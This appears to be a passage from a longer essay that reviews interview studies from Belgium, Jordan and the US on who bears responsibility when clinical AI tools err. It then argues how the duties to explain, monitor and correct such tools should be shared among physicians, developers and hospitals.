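Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium about a planned tool that would help read prostate scans and avoid needless biopsies. The patients wanted an identifiable physician behind every decision, and were more willing to accept a physician's error than the AI's. The researchers link this willingness to the physician's ability to explain and justify a decision. The physicians agreed that responsibility stays with them, but pointed out that they don't control how the tool works. One radiologist said that a tool isn't worth the money if physicians have to supervise everything and keep all the responsibility.

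The interviewers asked patients whether the doctor, the developer or both should be responsible. The question left out the hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may partly explain why the answers focused on physicians.

Clinicians in Jordan felt they could be blamed whatever they decided. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers, some of whom had never used clinical AI. A cardiologist expected to be questioned for overriding an AI that proved right, and to bear the responsibility if the AI was wrong. An intensive-care nurse said she would find it hard to challenge a doctor over an AI-based order she doubted, and that nurses "carry risk but not authority". She has the best claim of anyone in these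 studies to be excused under the control condition.

Several of the Jordanian participants wanted developers, institutions and clinicians to share accountability, with legal protection for clinicians who follow validated outputs in good faith. Many said that without such rules they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. Patients would then lose the benefit of the AI's good advice.

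For the US psychiatry study, published in 2025, researchers interviewed 42 physicians, only half of them psychiatrists, about imaginary AI tools. The interviews took place in early 2022, before most physicians had used a language model. The participants disagreed about whether the physician, the institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the colleague would still be at fault. That is too harsh if the colleague had good evidence that the program was reliable for such patients and had not neglected anything else.

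### Explaining, monitoring and correcting

The Belgian patients who wanted a physician behind every decision may have wanted someone to give them answers more than someone to blame. Blame for an outcome depends on what a person knew and could control at the time. The duties to explain, monitor and correct remain even when nobody is to blame, so each should go to whoever can do it best.

The physician is best placed to explain her decision because she knows the program's estimate, her own findings and her reasons for acting. She usually can't explain how the program works. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* notes that patients expect physicians to explain how medical AI works, which may be impossible if the system is opaque. The developer should therefore explain the program's design and limits in terms she can pass on to patients, and the hospital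 should explain why it chose the program and how often it has been wrong.

A single physician sees too few patients to monitor a program well. Suppose its sensitivity for clots falls from 90 to 70 per cent and she sees ten patients with clots a year. On average the program will now miss three of them instead of one, but in more than a third of years it will miss two or fewer by chance. A hospital that sees 300 patients with clots a year should expect about 90 misses instead of 30, and it would notice the increase if it followed up its patients.

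Correcting a program is the developer's job, but while the hospital waits for a fix, it can adjust the scores, give physicians more time or switch the program off. The physician can correct her own patient's care and report what went wrong.

The physician who relied on the 4 per cent score therefore still has duties, although she doesn't deserve blame. She has to treat the clot, tell the patient what happened and report the case. The hospital then has to count how many patients with that score had a clot. If about 4 in 100 did, the score matches the actual risk. If 12 in 100 did, these patients' risk is above the treatment threshold, and the hospital has to correct the score or stop using it.
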